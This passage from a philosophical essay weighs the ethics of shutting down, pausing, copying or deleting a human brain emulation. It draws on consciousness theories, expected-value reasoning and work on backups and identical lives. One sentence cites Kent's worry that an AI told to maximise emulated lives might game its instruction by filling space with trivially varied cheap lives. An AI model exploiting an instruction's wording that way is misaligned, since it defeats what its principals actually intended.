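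Both replies may be right about what some people would choose for themselves. A soldier or climber might reasonably regard a fresh copy as good enough. It doesn't follow that an operator may make this choice for someone who wants to go on living, any more than a surgeon may take a patient's kidney because other patients have willingly given theirs.

If the recluse has no copy, Mann and Aaronson can both object to the deletion. But Mann objects that the deletion would destroy a conscious mind, and nobody outside the machine can check whether there is one.

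## Whether shutdown ends anyone's experience

All the arguments about the recluse's lost years depend on two assumptions, that the recluse has experiences and that turning off the computer ends them. Someone who wants the hardware could deny either assumption. The emulation may never have been conscious, in which case it may have no happy years to lose. Or its experiences may never have depended on that computer, as the physicist Markus Müller's theory implies, and may continue after the shutdown.

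Kaufman stipulates that someone is there, but a real operator would have to judge how likely that was.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

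His main argument imagines tiny devices that replace a conscious person's neurons one after another:

1. Each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would have, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. The person therefore behaves as before and goes on saying that they are conscious.
3. By the time no neurons are left, the person's consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.
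4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one part made the difference between a full conscious life and nothing. We can then divide that part into ten smaller ones, replace those in turn and ask the same question again. In the end, either the consciousness fades or everything depends on a single minuscule component, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some stage the person was seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed and functioning as well as ever. This is hard to believe too.
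6. So the person most likely stays conscious throughout.

Nobody replaced the accident victim's neurons in this way. But the process would end with a system organised like the recluse's emulation, and if consciousness depends on a system's present organisation, it doesn't matter how the system got that way. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect.

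The argument assumes, as Chalmers openly says, that a program can reproduce everything a neuron contributes. If that is false, the first step fails. The fifth step is also doubtful, because people may know less about their own experience than they think. In a review essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention doubts that we know even seemingly obvious facts about human consciousness. Some patients with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see. However, those patients walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's imagined person can still sort red socks from green ones. It would be strange, but not contradictory, for someone's judgments about colour to stay perfect while their experience of colour disappeared.

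### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, leads to the opposite conclusion about ordinary computers. On this theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another's past and future states more as a whole than they do separately. Neurons in the cortex form dense feedback loops, so the cortex scores highly.

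A conventional computer calculates how one emulated neuron affects another by fetching stored numbers, combining them and storing the result. The chip's wiring is the same whether it is emulating a brain or running a spreadsheet. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how the physical components affect one another, and in a conventional computer they form no large integrated whole, so the theory implies that even a perfect emulation of the recluse's brain would not make the machine conscious in the way the recluse's brain was.

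A chip might also be conscious if its circuits physically affected one another as neurons do. Sandberg (2014) wrote in *Ethics of brain emulations* that an emulation has essentially the original brain's causal structure "when run on appropriate hardware" (quoted in Cision, *Can software suffer?*). Functionalists would count an ordinary data centre as appropriate hardware, but defenders of integrated information theory would not.

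The two sides also disagree about the gradual replacement. Chalmers allows the new components to be silicon circuits in the neurons' old places or processes on a distant computer that communicate with the brain by radio. For a functionalist, the choice makes no difference. On integrated information theory, the person might stay conscious in the first version but would lose consciousness at some stage in the second, without noticing. A defender of the theory must therefore accept something in step 4 or step 5 that Chalmers finds incredible. The defender can reply that computation explains what the person says and does, but that experience depends on something else.

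Whether an emulated person can be conscious is still disputed. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2025) calls it a minority view that consciousness is based in biology and can't occur in silicon. But even if consciousness can occur in silicon, it doesn't follow that a program on an ordinary computer can be conscious.

### What an operator could learn by watching

An operator couldn't tell whether the emulation is conscious by watching it, because both sides expect it to behave exactly the same. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is conscious and then hears it say, "Of course I'm conscious." A faithful emulation of a human being would say this in either case, so the operator should still think the chance is 50%. Chalmers remarks that we have no "consciousness meter" to check directly. Müller (2019) likewise says in *Law without law* that we couldn't draw any ultimate conclusions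 by observing a simulated mind or asking it questions.

Because the recluse is isolated, nobody hears even this testimony. If it was worthless as evidence of consciousness, the operator loses no evidence by not having it, but people may find it easier to shut down a silent machine than one that talks. Chalmers predicts that few of us will seriously doubt that our friends and relatives are conscious once they have had some of their neurons replaced and are behaving normally. Nobody sees the recluse behaving normally, but that doesn't make the recluse any less likely to be conscious.

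A conversation could still show the operator whether the program remembers the victim's life correctly, which matters because a functionalist should be less confident that a badly damaged emulation is conscious. It could also show whether the recluse is still happy. The operator might try to find this out by reading the emulation's memory instead, but that would be a serious intrusion and would only add detail about a computation that both sides already agree is taking place.

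### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

Sandberg proposed the "principle of assuming the most" for cases where we don't know whether shutdown would end anyone's experience. As Larsen's *Personal Identity, Model Welfare & Step-wise Transhumanism toward Whole-Brain Emulation* summarizes it, we should assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. We should therefore give an emulated mouse the care we owe a mouse, and the recluse the protection we owe a human being.

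Sandberg doesn't claim to know that emulations are conscious. Gizmodo reported him as saying that it is hard to know whether software can suffer and that we might want to be safe rather than sorry. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports his warning that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of" and that researchers might not be allowed to shut down. If even a failed emulation could have this protection, the recluse seems to have a strong claim to it.

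Whether it is always safer to assume that a machine has experiences depends on what we would give up to protect one that has none. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, questions the common assumption that including too many beings in the moral community is safer than including too few. She argues that the risks of attributing moral status to AI too readily are the more likely ones in the short term. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds*, which also discusses artificial beings, argues that an imbalance between the two kinds of mistake can guide what we do, but only if we assess the risks on good evidence.

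These are fair warnings about a general policy, but they are weaker reasons not to protect the recluse. We have better reason to think an emulation is conscious than to think most software is, because an emulation copies the organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious. Protecting the recluse by mistake would also tie up only one person's hardware. That could still be a serious loss if a human emulation needs most of a data centre that could otherwise run something that saves lives.

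### Weighing the chance that someone is there

The proposer might prefer to weigh the expected loss directly against the benefit. Let p be the probability that the emulated person is conscious, L the loss if a conscious person dies, and B the benefit of using the hardware for something else. The shutdown then has positive expected value only if B is greater than pL.

If L is the 40 units that the deprivation account gave for 40 good years, the results look like this:

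| Probability p | Expected loss pL | Shutdown for a benefit of 1 unit | Shutdown for a benefit of 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −19 | +10 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +29.6 |

If the freed hardware would run a spreadsheet worth one unit, an operator should shut down the recluse only if they think the chance that this ends someone's experience is below 1/40, or 2.5%. An operator who puts the chance at 50% should therefore leave the recluse running, while one who puts it at 1% should proceed with the shutdown.

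Doubts about whether emulations are conscious don't help a proposer who wants to replace the recluse with a happier emulated person. Suppose the recluse has 50 units of wellbeing ahead, the newcomer would have 60, and the probability that emulations are conscious is p. If they aren't conscious, neither life has any value, so the expected gain from the replacement is 60p − 50p = 10p. A lower p shrinks this gain but never makes it a loss. Doubt helps the proposer only if the new use of the hardware would be valuable whether or not emulations are conscious.

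It may also be a mistake to treat p as only the probability of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that some philosophers think a being can have moral status or rights without being conscious. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the recluse is conscious, and a 10% chance that the recluse's plans and preferences would matter just as much if the recluse were not. The probability that shutdown destroys something that matters is then 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.10) = 0.109. The expected loss rises from 0.4 units to about 4.4, so the spreadsheet no longer justifies the shutdown.

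One objection to deciding by expected value alone is that nobody knows what value of p to use. Someone who finds Chalmers convincing might put p at 90%, and a defender of integrated information theory might put it below 1%. These estimates are on opposite sides of the 2.5% threshold, and no experiment on the emulation would bring them closer together.

Expected value can also give tiny probabilities too much influence. If an emulated person could have ten million good years ahead, even a one-in-a-million chance that the emulation is conscious makes the expected loss from shutdown ten good years. The operator might then have to protect almost any program that anyone had ever suspected of being conscious.

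The calculation also doesn't show how badly things could go. Suppose an operator deletes 1,000 recluses at p = 0.01, each for a benefit of one unit. The expected gain is 1,000 − 400 = 600 units. But if all the emulations run on the same kind of machine, either all of them are conscious or none are. The operator then faces a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, rather than trading about ten deaths for 1,000 units. Someone could reasonably refuse this gamble even though its expected value is positive.

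The most serious objection is that the recluse bears the risk and somebody else gets the benefit. Suppose a demolition crew think there is a 1% chance that someone is asleep in a building. Most people would say they mustn't go ahead, even if the cleared land is worth more than a hundredth of a life. The crew would be reckless even if the building turned out to be empty. We do let drivers impose some risk of death on pedestrians, so a rule against all such risks would be too strict. But the risk from an ordinary car journey is far below 1%, and pedestrians benefit from having roads, while the recluse gets nothing from the spreadsheet.

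### Müller's theory of what happens next

Müller's argument works even if the simulated person has a first-person perspective. Physicists usually start with a description of the world and work out what observers in it will see. Müller reverses the order and starts with what an observer should expect to experience next.

Müller imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan and simulate them. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the computer. The doctor calls this a "non-question", because there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing more to know. Müller thinks something must determine what the patient goes on to experience, even if nobody else can check it.

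His theory starts from two assumptions. The first is that, at any moment, you are a pattern of information, which includes your memories and everything else stored in you, conscious or not. You are not the brain or computer that holds the pattern, and if several machines hold the same pattern, you are not any particular one of them. The second is that your present pattern alone determines the probabilities of what you will be next. These probabilities match the predictions of an ideal method of induction that finds regularities in the pattern and extends them.

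To make "ideal" precise, Müller uses a branch of mathematics called algorithmic information theory. In one version, the probability of a pattern x is

**m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x**

where the length is in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a regularity that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Simple patterns therefore tend to continue. If you have seen nothing but ones so far, you will probably see another one.

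Müller distinguishes closed simulations from open ones. A closed simulation depends only on the program it started with, plus random numbers if it needs them, and takes in nothing from outside. In an open simulation, information flows in from our world. His argument about shutting down a closed simulation goes like this:

1. The inhabitant is a pattern of information, and is not the computer.
2. What the inhabitant experiences next depends only on the present pattern and the rules of induction.
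3. After a long run, the pattern contains plenty of evidence about the simulated world, so induction predicts that the same world will continue.
4. Turning off the computer changes neither the inhabitant's last pattern nor the mathematics of induction.
5. So the inhabitant goes on experiencing the simulated world, and we merely stop being able to see it.

Müller says that such a simulation is more of a "movie" than a "zoo", and that destroying a film doesn't affect its characters. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which discusses his framework, describes the claim about shutdown as a "theory-dependent prediction" that doesn't follow from physics or computer science alone. The argument depends almost entirely on its first two steps, and someone who thinks that the recluse's experiences happen because a processor is running has no reason to accept the second step.

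### Whether the recluse is in a closed simulation

The recluse seems at first to fit Müller's definition well, because they have cut off all communication. If we treat the scan as part of the initial program, nothing from outside has entered since the isolation began.

But the definition was meant to cover cases in which the simulation alone best explains the inhabitant's state. The recluse remembers a childhood on Earth, an accident and a request for solitude. Induction from those memories would point to our world, with its hospitals, scanners and computers. A program that left out our world would have to include the whole scan, perhaps a petabyte, as unexplained data, whereas one that included our world could account for much of the scan through simple physical laws. Müller says that when patterns from outside enter a simulation, the best explanation of its inhabitant's states comes to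 involve the external world, and our choices start to affect what happens to the inhabitant. By this reasoning, the recluse's simulation is open.

Several decades of solitude might weaken the connection. Müller expects the boundary between open and closed to be gradual, and thinks a small amount of outside influence may not matter. But in the only version of the theory he has worked out mathematically, each new state adds one bit to the last and erases nothing, so the recluse would never lose their memories of our world. Müller regards this as a defect and is working on a version that allows forgetting.

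Müller's advice is "don't talk to your simulation", and to be nice if you do. If the recluse's simulation really were closed, an operator who asked permission before shutting it down would open it, and could make a harmless shutdown harmful. This consequence of the distinction is odd, because we normally think that asking first makes us less likely to wrong someone.

### Whether the theory would excuse ordinary killing

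Müller thinks there are moral limits on what we may do to people and animals with bodies. He treats a living guinea pig as a special case of an open simulation, with its brain as the hardware. What we do to the guinea pig changes the probability that it will suffer, so torturing it is wrong. Beating up a human being is wrong for the same reason.

This explains what is wrong with causing pain better than it explains what is wrong with a painless killing. Müller imagines that Alice and Bob see an approaching meteorite that has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. Alice may well see Bob die. But on the theory, every state leads to another, so Bob himself can't go on to experience nothing. His own future doesn't include the outcome in which the meteorite hits him, and something else happens to him instead. Müller calls this "subjective immortality". The same reasoning would apply if a gunman had killed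 Bob.

Müller leaves open, for a future version of the theory, whether Bob's next experience will be pleasant and whether Bob will remember his life. He speculates that the impact might erase much of Bob's memory, so that he would start afresh. He also doubts that the theory supports "quantum suicide", the idea that someone could safely risk death repeatedly because they would only ever experience surviving.

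A defender of the theory could therefore still condemn murder, because the murderer takes the victim out of a shared world, causes grief and may destroy everything the victim remembers. Most of these reasons also apply to the recluse if their simulation is open. The recluse may lose their memories and their half-finished exploration of solitude. So even if the theory is right that experience never ends, it doesn't follow that deleting a scanned human being is harmless.

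The theory also implies that running a closed simulation of torture would be ethically unproblematic, because the simulated world exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it. Müller accepts this, and compares running the simulation to watching a war documentary, which doesn't injure the soldiers. Many people will take this implication as a reason to reject the theory.

The theory's implications for shutdown also seem hard to confirm, because nobody outside could observe the inhabitant's continued experience. Müller hopes that the theory's success in physics would give us indirect reason to trust its stranger predictions, and he argues that it helps explain why we find ourselves in a world with simple laws. But he designed it to agree with existing physics in ordinary experiments, so those experiments give us little reason to prefer it to the usual view.

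An operator would need to be very confident in Müller's theory before relying on it. Let q be the probability that the theory is true and that the recluse's simulation counts as closed. The expected loss from a shutdown is p(1 − q)L. If p is 0.5 and L is 40, a q of 10% lowers the expected loss only from 20 units to 18. The spreadsheet's single unit would outweigh the loss only if q were above 95%.

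## Copies, backups and pauses, 2006 to 2026

Turning off one machine could end the experience it produces while the same experience continues on another. Suppose two computers run the recluse from the same starting state, with identical simulated surroundings and the same stored list of random numbers. Neither receives outside input, so the two stay in step, and both recluses look up from a book at the same moment. An operator who wants one of the machines could argue that deleting either copy removes nothing from the world, because every thought in it also occurs in the other.

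### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He separates this from the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that the alternative, Unification, has consequences he finds far-fetched. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason not to do it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere.

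He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would exist already. We would also struggle to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers get wildly wrong readings from good instruments. Such observers are rare, so we can normally assume that we aren't among them. But if each distinct experience occurs only once, the wrong readings are as common as the right ones.

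Someone who believed in Unification could look for another way to avoid these results, since Bostrom says only that the alternatives would be less natural. But the operator can't apply Unification only to the recluse, because in an infinite universe it would make every painless killing harmless, including killing the operator.

If Duplication is true and a good year counts as one unit, two synchronised recluses with 40 good years ahead of each have 80 units between them, and deleting one leaves 40. If Unification is true, they have only 40 units between them, and deleting one leaves that total unchanged.

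Bostrom also asks when a second experience begins. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running one mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the length of every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second stream of experience starts when the insulation goes in. From then on, each half could respond independently to a different input, even if their inputs never differ.

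Bostrom doesn't discuss reversing the split, but the reverse case is a problem for the idea that deleting a synchronised copy is like killing. Suppose the operator takes two computers running synchronised copies of the recluse, pushes them together and removes the insulation between them. By Bostrom's reasoning, two streams of experience have become one, so half the experience has gone. Yet nothing has stopped running, and it is hard to believe that anyone has died. Switching off one of the two computers instead would also leave a single recluse with all the memories and plans that both had. The cases differ in that both computers contribute to the merged one, whereas a computer that someone switches off contributes to nothing. But that is a difference in what happens to the hardware, and it seems strange that whether someone has been killed would depend on it.

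So Duplication could be true without every lost stream being a death. Bostrom also argues that the amount of experience needn't be a whole number. If a computer has unreliable parts that by luck give all the right outputs, he thinks it might produce something like 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel no fainter to the person having it, but there would be less of it, in the way that one person's headache is less pain than two people's identical headaches.

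### Ten identical lives

The physicist Adrian Kent asked what identical lives are worth. His thought experiment, first posted in 2017 and revised in 2019, closely resembles Kaufman's case. In the revised version, *Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019), he imagines emulations that nobody observes and that affect nothing outside their computers. The only reason to run them is that a typical human life is good in itself. Because a life alone might be miserable, he gives each person a simulated world with what seem to be other people in it. Readers who think a deceived life has no value can substitute a whole emulated community.

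Alice, Bob and others are 21 years old and terminally ill, with healthy brains that doctors have just enough time to scan. For some reason there are only four options:

- run Alice's life N times at once, on different computers
- run Alice's life N times in a row
- run N different people's lives at once
- run N different people's lives in a row

The repeated lives are identical, including their random numbers, and all the candidates would have equally good lives. Kent assumes that nothing will interrupt the series, so he sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. He finds it much harder to say whether N runs of Alice are as good as one run each of N people. If they are, we should probably choose Alice, because one scan is cheaper than many.

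Kent describes two intuitions against this. The first, replication futility, is that running Alice's life again adds no value, even for Alice. Someone might believe this because they accept Unification, but Kent points out that they could also accept Duplication and hold that the repeated experiences are real but have no value. The second, replication inferiority, is that the repeats have some value, but less than the lives of different people would have.

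The table below compares the views for ten identical lives, each worth V when run alone. Kent does not say how quickly the value of repeats might decline, so the middle row assumes that each is worth half as much as the one before.

| View | Value of ten identical lives | Cost of deleting one of the ten at the start | Cost of deleting the only one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 10V | V | V |
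| Replication inferiority | between V and 10V (here about 2V) | here about 0.002V | V |
| Replication futility | V | 0 | V |

If the operator deletes a copy partway through its life, the losses are smaller, because part of the life has already happened. The last column is the same on every view, so resolving this dispute wouldn't strengthen the case for deleting a recluse who has no copy.

Even on replication futility, deleting a spare copy raises the risk of losing the person, which the table leaves out. In *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, an online discussion of whether two identical simulations are better than one, a participant points out that the second is insurance against losing the first. Suppose each machine has an independent 10% chance of failing early. The chance of losing the recluse is then 1% with two machines and 10% with one. If 40 units are at stake, deleting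 the spare means an expected loss of 0.09 × 40 = 3.6 units, even if the spare adds nothing while both machines work.

Kent supports replication inferiority mostly by appealing to intuitions he finds hard to deny. Diminishing value is usually explained by people getting tired of more of the same thing, such as an eleventh orange. That explanation doesn't apply to copies of Alice, because nobody meets the eleventh Alice and she doesn't remember the other ten. Still, he thinks it would be less good to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year of emulated life, but hardly more glad to hear that the same year would run again elsewhere. He also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice many lives and everyone else none.

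Kent finds some support in Parfit, who he suggests leaned towards replication futility. Parfit thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, although the two lives together would be twice as long. I doubt that this shows much about identical lives, because Parfit's two people go on to live different ones. If he gave the extra years little weight, it can't have been because the second life repeated the first.

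Kent's question is also about which lives to create, whereas deleting one of ten running copies affects someone who already exists. Fairness is a reason to give the next machine to Bob, but much less clearly a reason to take one from an Alice who is using it. On the deprivation account, if each copy is a separate person, the deleted one loses 40 good years, however many others enjoy the same years. The loss looks smaller if we care about psychological links, since the surviving copy's next thought follows perfectly from the deleted copy's last one. But the deleted copy did nothing to cause that thought, which follows only because of how the copies were designed.

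### Replaying the happiest moments

Kent's alternatives lead to very different answers to Kaufman's question about replaying someone's happiest moments. Suppose the recluse's best hour was three times as good as an average one, and an average year counts as one unit of value. If values add up, looping that hour for 40 years produces 120 units, while letting the recluse carry on normally produces 40. Under replication futility, the loop produces no value, because the hour has already happened. If each replay is worth half as much as the last, all the replays together are worth less than the original hour.

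Most people would be appalled if someone stopped the recluse's life to loop one good hour of it, which seems to count against adding values up. But if the operator looped the recluse's worst hour for 40 years instead, it would be very hard to say that only the first occurrence mattered and the replays were harmless. Bostrom makes this point about copying a brain in pain, and it applies whether the repeats run on different machines or on the same one. Kent assumes that V is positive, so he doesn't have to say what replication futility implies about bad lives.

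Someone could hold that repeated suffering counts every time and repeated happiness doesn't, but they would need to explain the difference. It seems easier to explain the reaction to the happy loop by what the loop prevents. The looped recluse never finds out what comes after that hour, finishes anything or learns anything new. We can object to that without claiming that a repeated pleasure is worth nothing. If that's right, the case gives us little reason to think that deleting one of two synchronised copies loses nothing of value.

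### Copies that are not quite identical

Exact copies may be rare in practice. One participant in the online discussion says that problems such as lost network packets, memory errors and software upgrades could make two copies diverge. Another replies that the video game *StarCraft* already keeps simulations on different computers synchronized during multiplayer games.

Kent argues that small differences wouldn't matter much anyway:

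1. If one spot in Alice's visual field is briefly the wrong shade, once or twice in her life and with no later effects, her life is worth almost exactly what it was.
2. So N perfect copies of Alice are worth almost the same as N copies that each have their own slight glitch.
3. So if N perfect copies are worth no more than one, N slightly different copies are worth hardly any more than one.

Anyone who accepts replication futility therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that copies count in full as soon as a single pixel differs.

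The second step assumes that the value of a group of lives changes smoothly as the lives change, which is plausible but not obvious. If it does, we need to know how different two lives must be before both count fully. Kent writes d(L, L′) for the distance between lives L and L′, and asks for a rule of this form:

**if d(L, L′) < ε, then |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)**

Lives that are similar enough have nearly equal value, and the permitted difference, δ(ε), shrinks to zero as ε does. This covers only the value of each individual life, so we'd need another rule for the value of a group of similar lives. Kent raises the problem because he imagines an artificial intelligence instructed to maximise the number of emulated lives. If we told it only that identical lives don't count separately, it might fill space with trivial variations on whichever life takes the fewest resources to emulate.

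Nobody has such a measure, and Kent worries that people might use one to class some groups of living humans as too alike to count fully. He thinks it may be wise to treat the distance between any two people alive today as infinite for all practical purposes, and he warns that other measures could become "lightly coded attempts to dehumanize some disfavoured groups".

Kent's argument about glitches works only if emulated people who began as copies of one another aren't all infinitely far apart. So the distance has to grow as the copies live separately, and how fast it grows may depend on how they live. Suppose two copies of the recluse spend ten years alone with the same books, while two copies of the recluse's sister spend ten years in different cities with different friends. The copies of the recluse will probably stay more alike. On replication inferiority, deleting one of them would then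 be less bad than deleting one copy of the sister, because the recluse has had a quiet life. That seems unfair to the recluse, who may have got as much out of those ten years as anyone.

### Restoring someone from a backup

A backup isn't running, so it has no experiences. It matters because someone could start it. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. An emulated person could instead have what he called a partial death, in which an accident destroys them and someone restores them from a backup without their latest memories.

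In March 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described a similar case in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. Shriya is a conscious, humanlike AI who makes an expensive backup once a year. She isn't an emulation of a human brain, but the case would work the same way if she were. A parachuting accident destroys her in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives in a new body, restored from a backup made in March. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her companion Alaleh tells her what she has missed, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to dying in a video game and going back to the last save point.

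He then makes the backup older. If Shriya hasn't been able to afford a new one for ten years, a 25-year-old replaces a 35-year-old. If her last backup dates from when she was five, the new Shriya will be nothing like the old one and will probably grow into a very different person. He thinks this would be much more like death, and death for such beings may be a matter of degree.

The simple deprivation formula can't explain this. If the restored person is Shriya, she has all her future years ahead of her however old the backup is, so she seems to lose nothing by going back to age five. McMahan's idea of discounting the future for weak psychological links works better. Suppose the recluse has 40 good years ahead, and count those years only to the extent that the restored person preserves the recluse's present memories, plans and character. The percentages here are invented:

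| Age of the backup | Links preserved | Loss to the recluse, out of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| Ten years | 60% | 16 |
| Made at age five | 5% | 38 |

Losing a day by being restored from a backup is a nuisance, like forgetting an evening after drinking too much. Losing ten years could mean losing a marriage, a career or a change of religion. If an adult were replaced by a backup made at age five, the restored child would have a whole life ahead, but that would be little comfort to the adult.

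Schwitzgebel asks whether losing the months since the backup is more like amnesia than death. One of his thought experiments gives a reason to think it is worse than amnesia. He imagines Shriya's backup going into a second body immediately, in March. By August the two Shriyas would have lived separately for five months, and he suggests that neither would be responsible for crimes the other had committed since March. He notes that this differs from the original story only in when someone starts the backup. If the first Shriya dies in August, she has the same psychological relation to the survivor in both versions, yet her death seems far more serious when the second Shriya is already alive.

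Counting futures explains part of this. If two Shriyas are alive in August and one dies, one of two futures is lost. If the backup is still in storage, there is one future before the accident and one after the restoration. This explains why the first outcome is worse, but it doesn't show that death is any worse for the Shriya who dies. If what matters to her is how much of her survives in someone else, she should feel the same about both cases. So anyone who thinks a recent backup makes death trivial should think a recent copy does too, which is much harder to accept once the copy has a life of its own.

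The recluse may have a backup too, if the hospital kept the scan it made after the accident. If the emulation has run for a year, someone restored from the scan would remember the accident but not the solitude. They'd lose only a year, but it would be the year that so delighted the recluse, and the restored person might decide to spend the next one with friends.

Consent also matters. Live Science reports that it is an open question whether an emulated person may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting someone to delete the suffering version and start a backup. Shriya chose to jump out of an aeroplane knowing she had a backup, which may have made her more reckless. The recluse has taken no such risk, so an operator who deletes them and starts the old scan can't claim that the recluse accepted the loss.

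### Deleting a backup that nobody turns out to need

One of Schwitzgebel's variations reverses Kaufman's case. Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup while she is alive and well. She never needs it, and nobody notices it is gone. Schwitzgebel thinks Dr. Evil "has surely wronged Shriya by putting her at risk". He isn't sure how serious the wrong is, or whether it is closer to assault or to ordinary reckless endangerment.

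This seems right to me, and it's a problem for the claim that an act is harmless if no one would notice. Shriya loses no experience, whereas the recluse would lose 40 years of it. Anyone who agrees that Dr. Evil has wronged Shriya can't defend the shutdown by saying no one would notice.

The size of the risk gives some idea of how wrong it is to delete a backup. If there is a 2% chance that the recluse's machine will fail and someone will then restore a fresh backup, deleting that backup causes an expected loss of up to 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units. If nobody would have restored it, the expected loss is zero, though the person who deletes it may still have broken a promise or destroyed something that wasn't theirs.

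Backups could also count against the people who have them. Schwitzgebel asks whether firefighters should save two ordinary humans or two AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He tentatively favours the humans, but observes that a general policy of this kind would make being irreplaceable a privilege, and AI persons wouldn't have fully equal rights. A recluse might then be deleted first because the hospital had carefully stored the scan.

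### Whether a pause harms anyone

Philosophers disagree about whether something in suspended animation is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frozen embryos and dried-out water bears, tiny animals whose vital processes almost stop, and lists four theorists who deny that such things are alive. But we can see what a paused recluse could lose without deciding whether they are alive.

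A pause that ends takes no experience away from the recluse, which makes it milder than a human coma. Someone who spends a month unconscious usually ages by a month and so loses a month of conscious life, but the recluse's program doesn't age while it is stored on the disk.

The harm of a pause comes mainly from the risk of losing the stored file before the recluse is restarted. Suppose that risk is 1% each year. The file then has about a 90% chance of surviving a ten-year pause, so the recluse loses about four of their 40 units on average. For a 100-year pause, the chance of survival is only about 37%, and the expected loss is about 25 units. An operator who pauses the recluse for a century without looking after the disk is risking the recluse's life without having been asked to.

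Some people might even want a long pause. Kamm (1993), in *Morality, Mortality*, asks why death is bad for us if it involves no experience. Part of her answer is that, apart from losing the good things death prevents, we may dread everything being over for good. Her example is Limbo Man, who has a fixed amount of conscious life left and would rather go into a coma and have it later, which puts off the end without giving him any more experience. A review of her later book *Almost Over* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the choice as one between dying a year from now and spending a hundred years in a coma, waking up, and dying a year after that.

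The reviewer, Christopher Belshaw, thinks Limbo Man is making a mistake, because a last year among familiar things is better than one in a world that has become strange. And if everything on Earth stopped for a century and then resumed without anyone being able to tell, Belshaw sees no reason to want the delay. The recluse's case is very close to this one, because a pause stops their whole world along with them. If Belshaw is right, a safe pause neither helps nor harms the recluse. If Limbo Man is right, stretching 40 years over several centuries might be a favour to a recluse who shares his preference. Either way, the recluse has little reason to object to a safe pause, except that they asked to be left alone and nobody consulted them.

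### A pause that never ends

If nobody ever restarts the program, the recluse loses as much experience from the pause as from deletion. Nagel thought that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into an immediate coma that lasted 20 years and ended in death. This suggests that most people in the recluse's place would have little preference between a permanent pause and deletion.

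Kamm thinks there is still a moral difference. Karhu's *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* quotes her 1993 book, where she says that we wouldn't treat someone who put another person into a permanent coma as harshly as a killer. She holds that killing is wrong partly because one person decides that another will no longer exist. On this view, deletion may be worse than an endless pause because only deletion destroys the recluse.

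Karhu argues that pausing an emulation and deleting it are equally wrong if they take away the same amount of conscious life. His best example is an attack on the reticular activating system, a small network in the brainstem that is necessary for any consciousness. If someone destroys it, the victim never wakes, although most of their memories and character remain intact. If someone destroys the cortex instead, the memories and character are lost too. Karhu finds it implausible that the second attack is worse just because of which part it damages. After the first, the victim's psychology survives but is "only 'stored'", like that of a paused emulation.

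Karhu also argues that it doesn't matter that someone could restart the recluse, while nobody can repair that brainstem, if no one ever will restart the recluse. Suppose a drug could revive a murder victim, but the murderer knows that the owner of the only dose will never use it. The murder is reversible in practice, but it doesn't seem any less wrong. The same goes for an operator who pauses the recluse knowing that no one will ever restart the program, and for one who deletes the running program and defends this by citing a backup that no one will ever run.

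A paused person may still exist without experiencing anything. McMahan holds that we cease to exist when we irreversibly lose the capacity for consciousness. If we apply his view to computers, a paused recluse whom someone could restart hasn't irreversibly lost that capacity, and so might exist on a disk for a thousand years without having a single thought. If this is survival, it's hard to see what value it has for the recluse.

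I think Karhu is right about an operator who knows that the pause will never end. But real operators rarely know this, and even a small chance of a restart has value. If the chance is 5%, the recluse loses 38 units on average from the pause and 40 from deletion. It also matters who acts next. Suppose one operator pauses the recluse, meaning to restart them in a year, and another wipes the disk a month later because the file looks unused. The recluse feels nothing either time, but only the second operator takes away their future.

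### What storage does to the case for freeing the hardware

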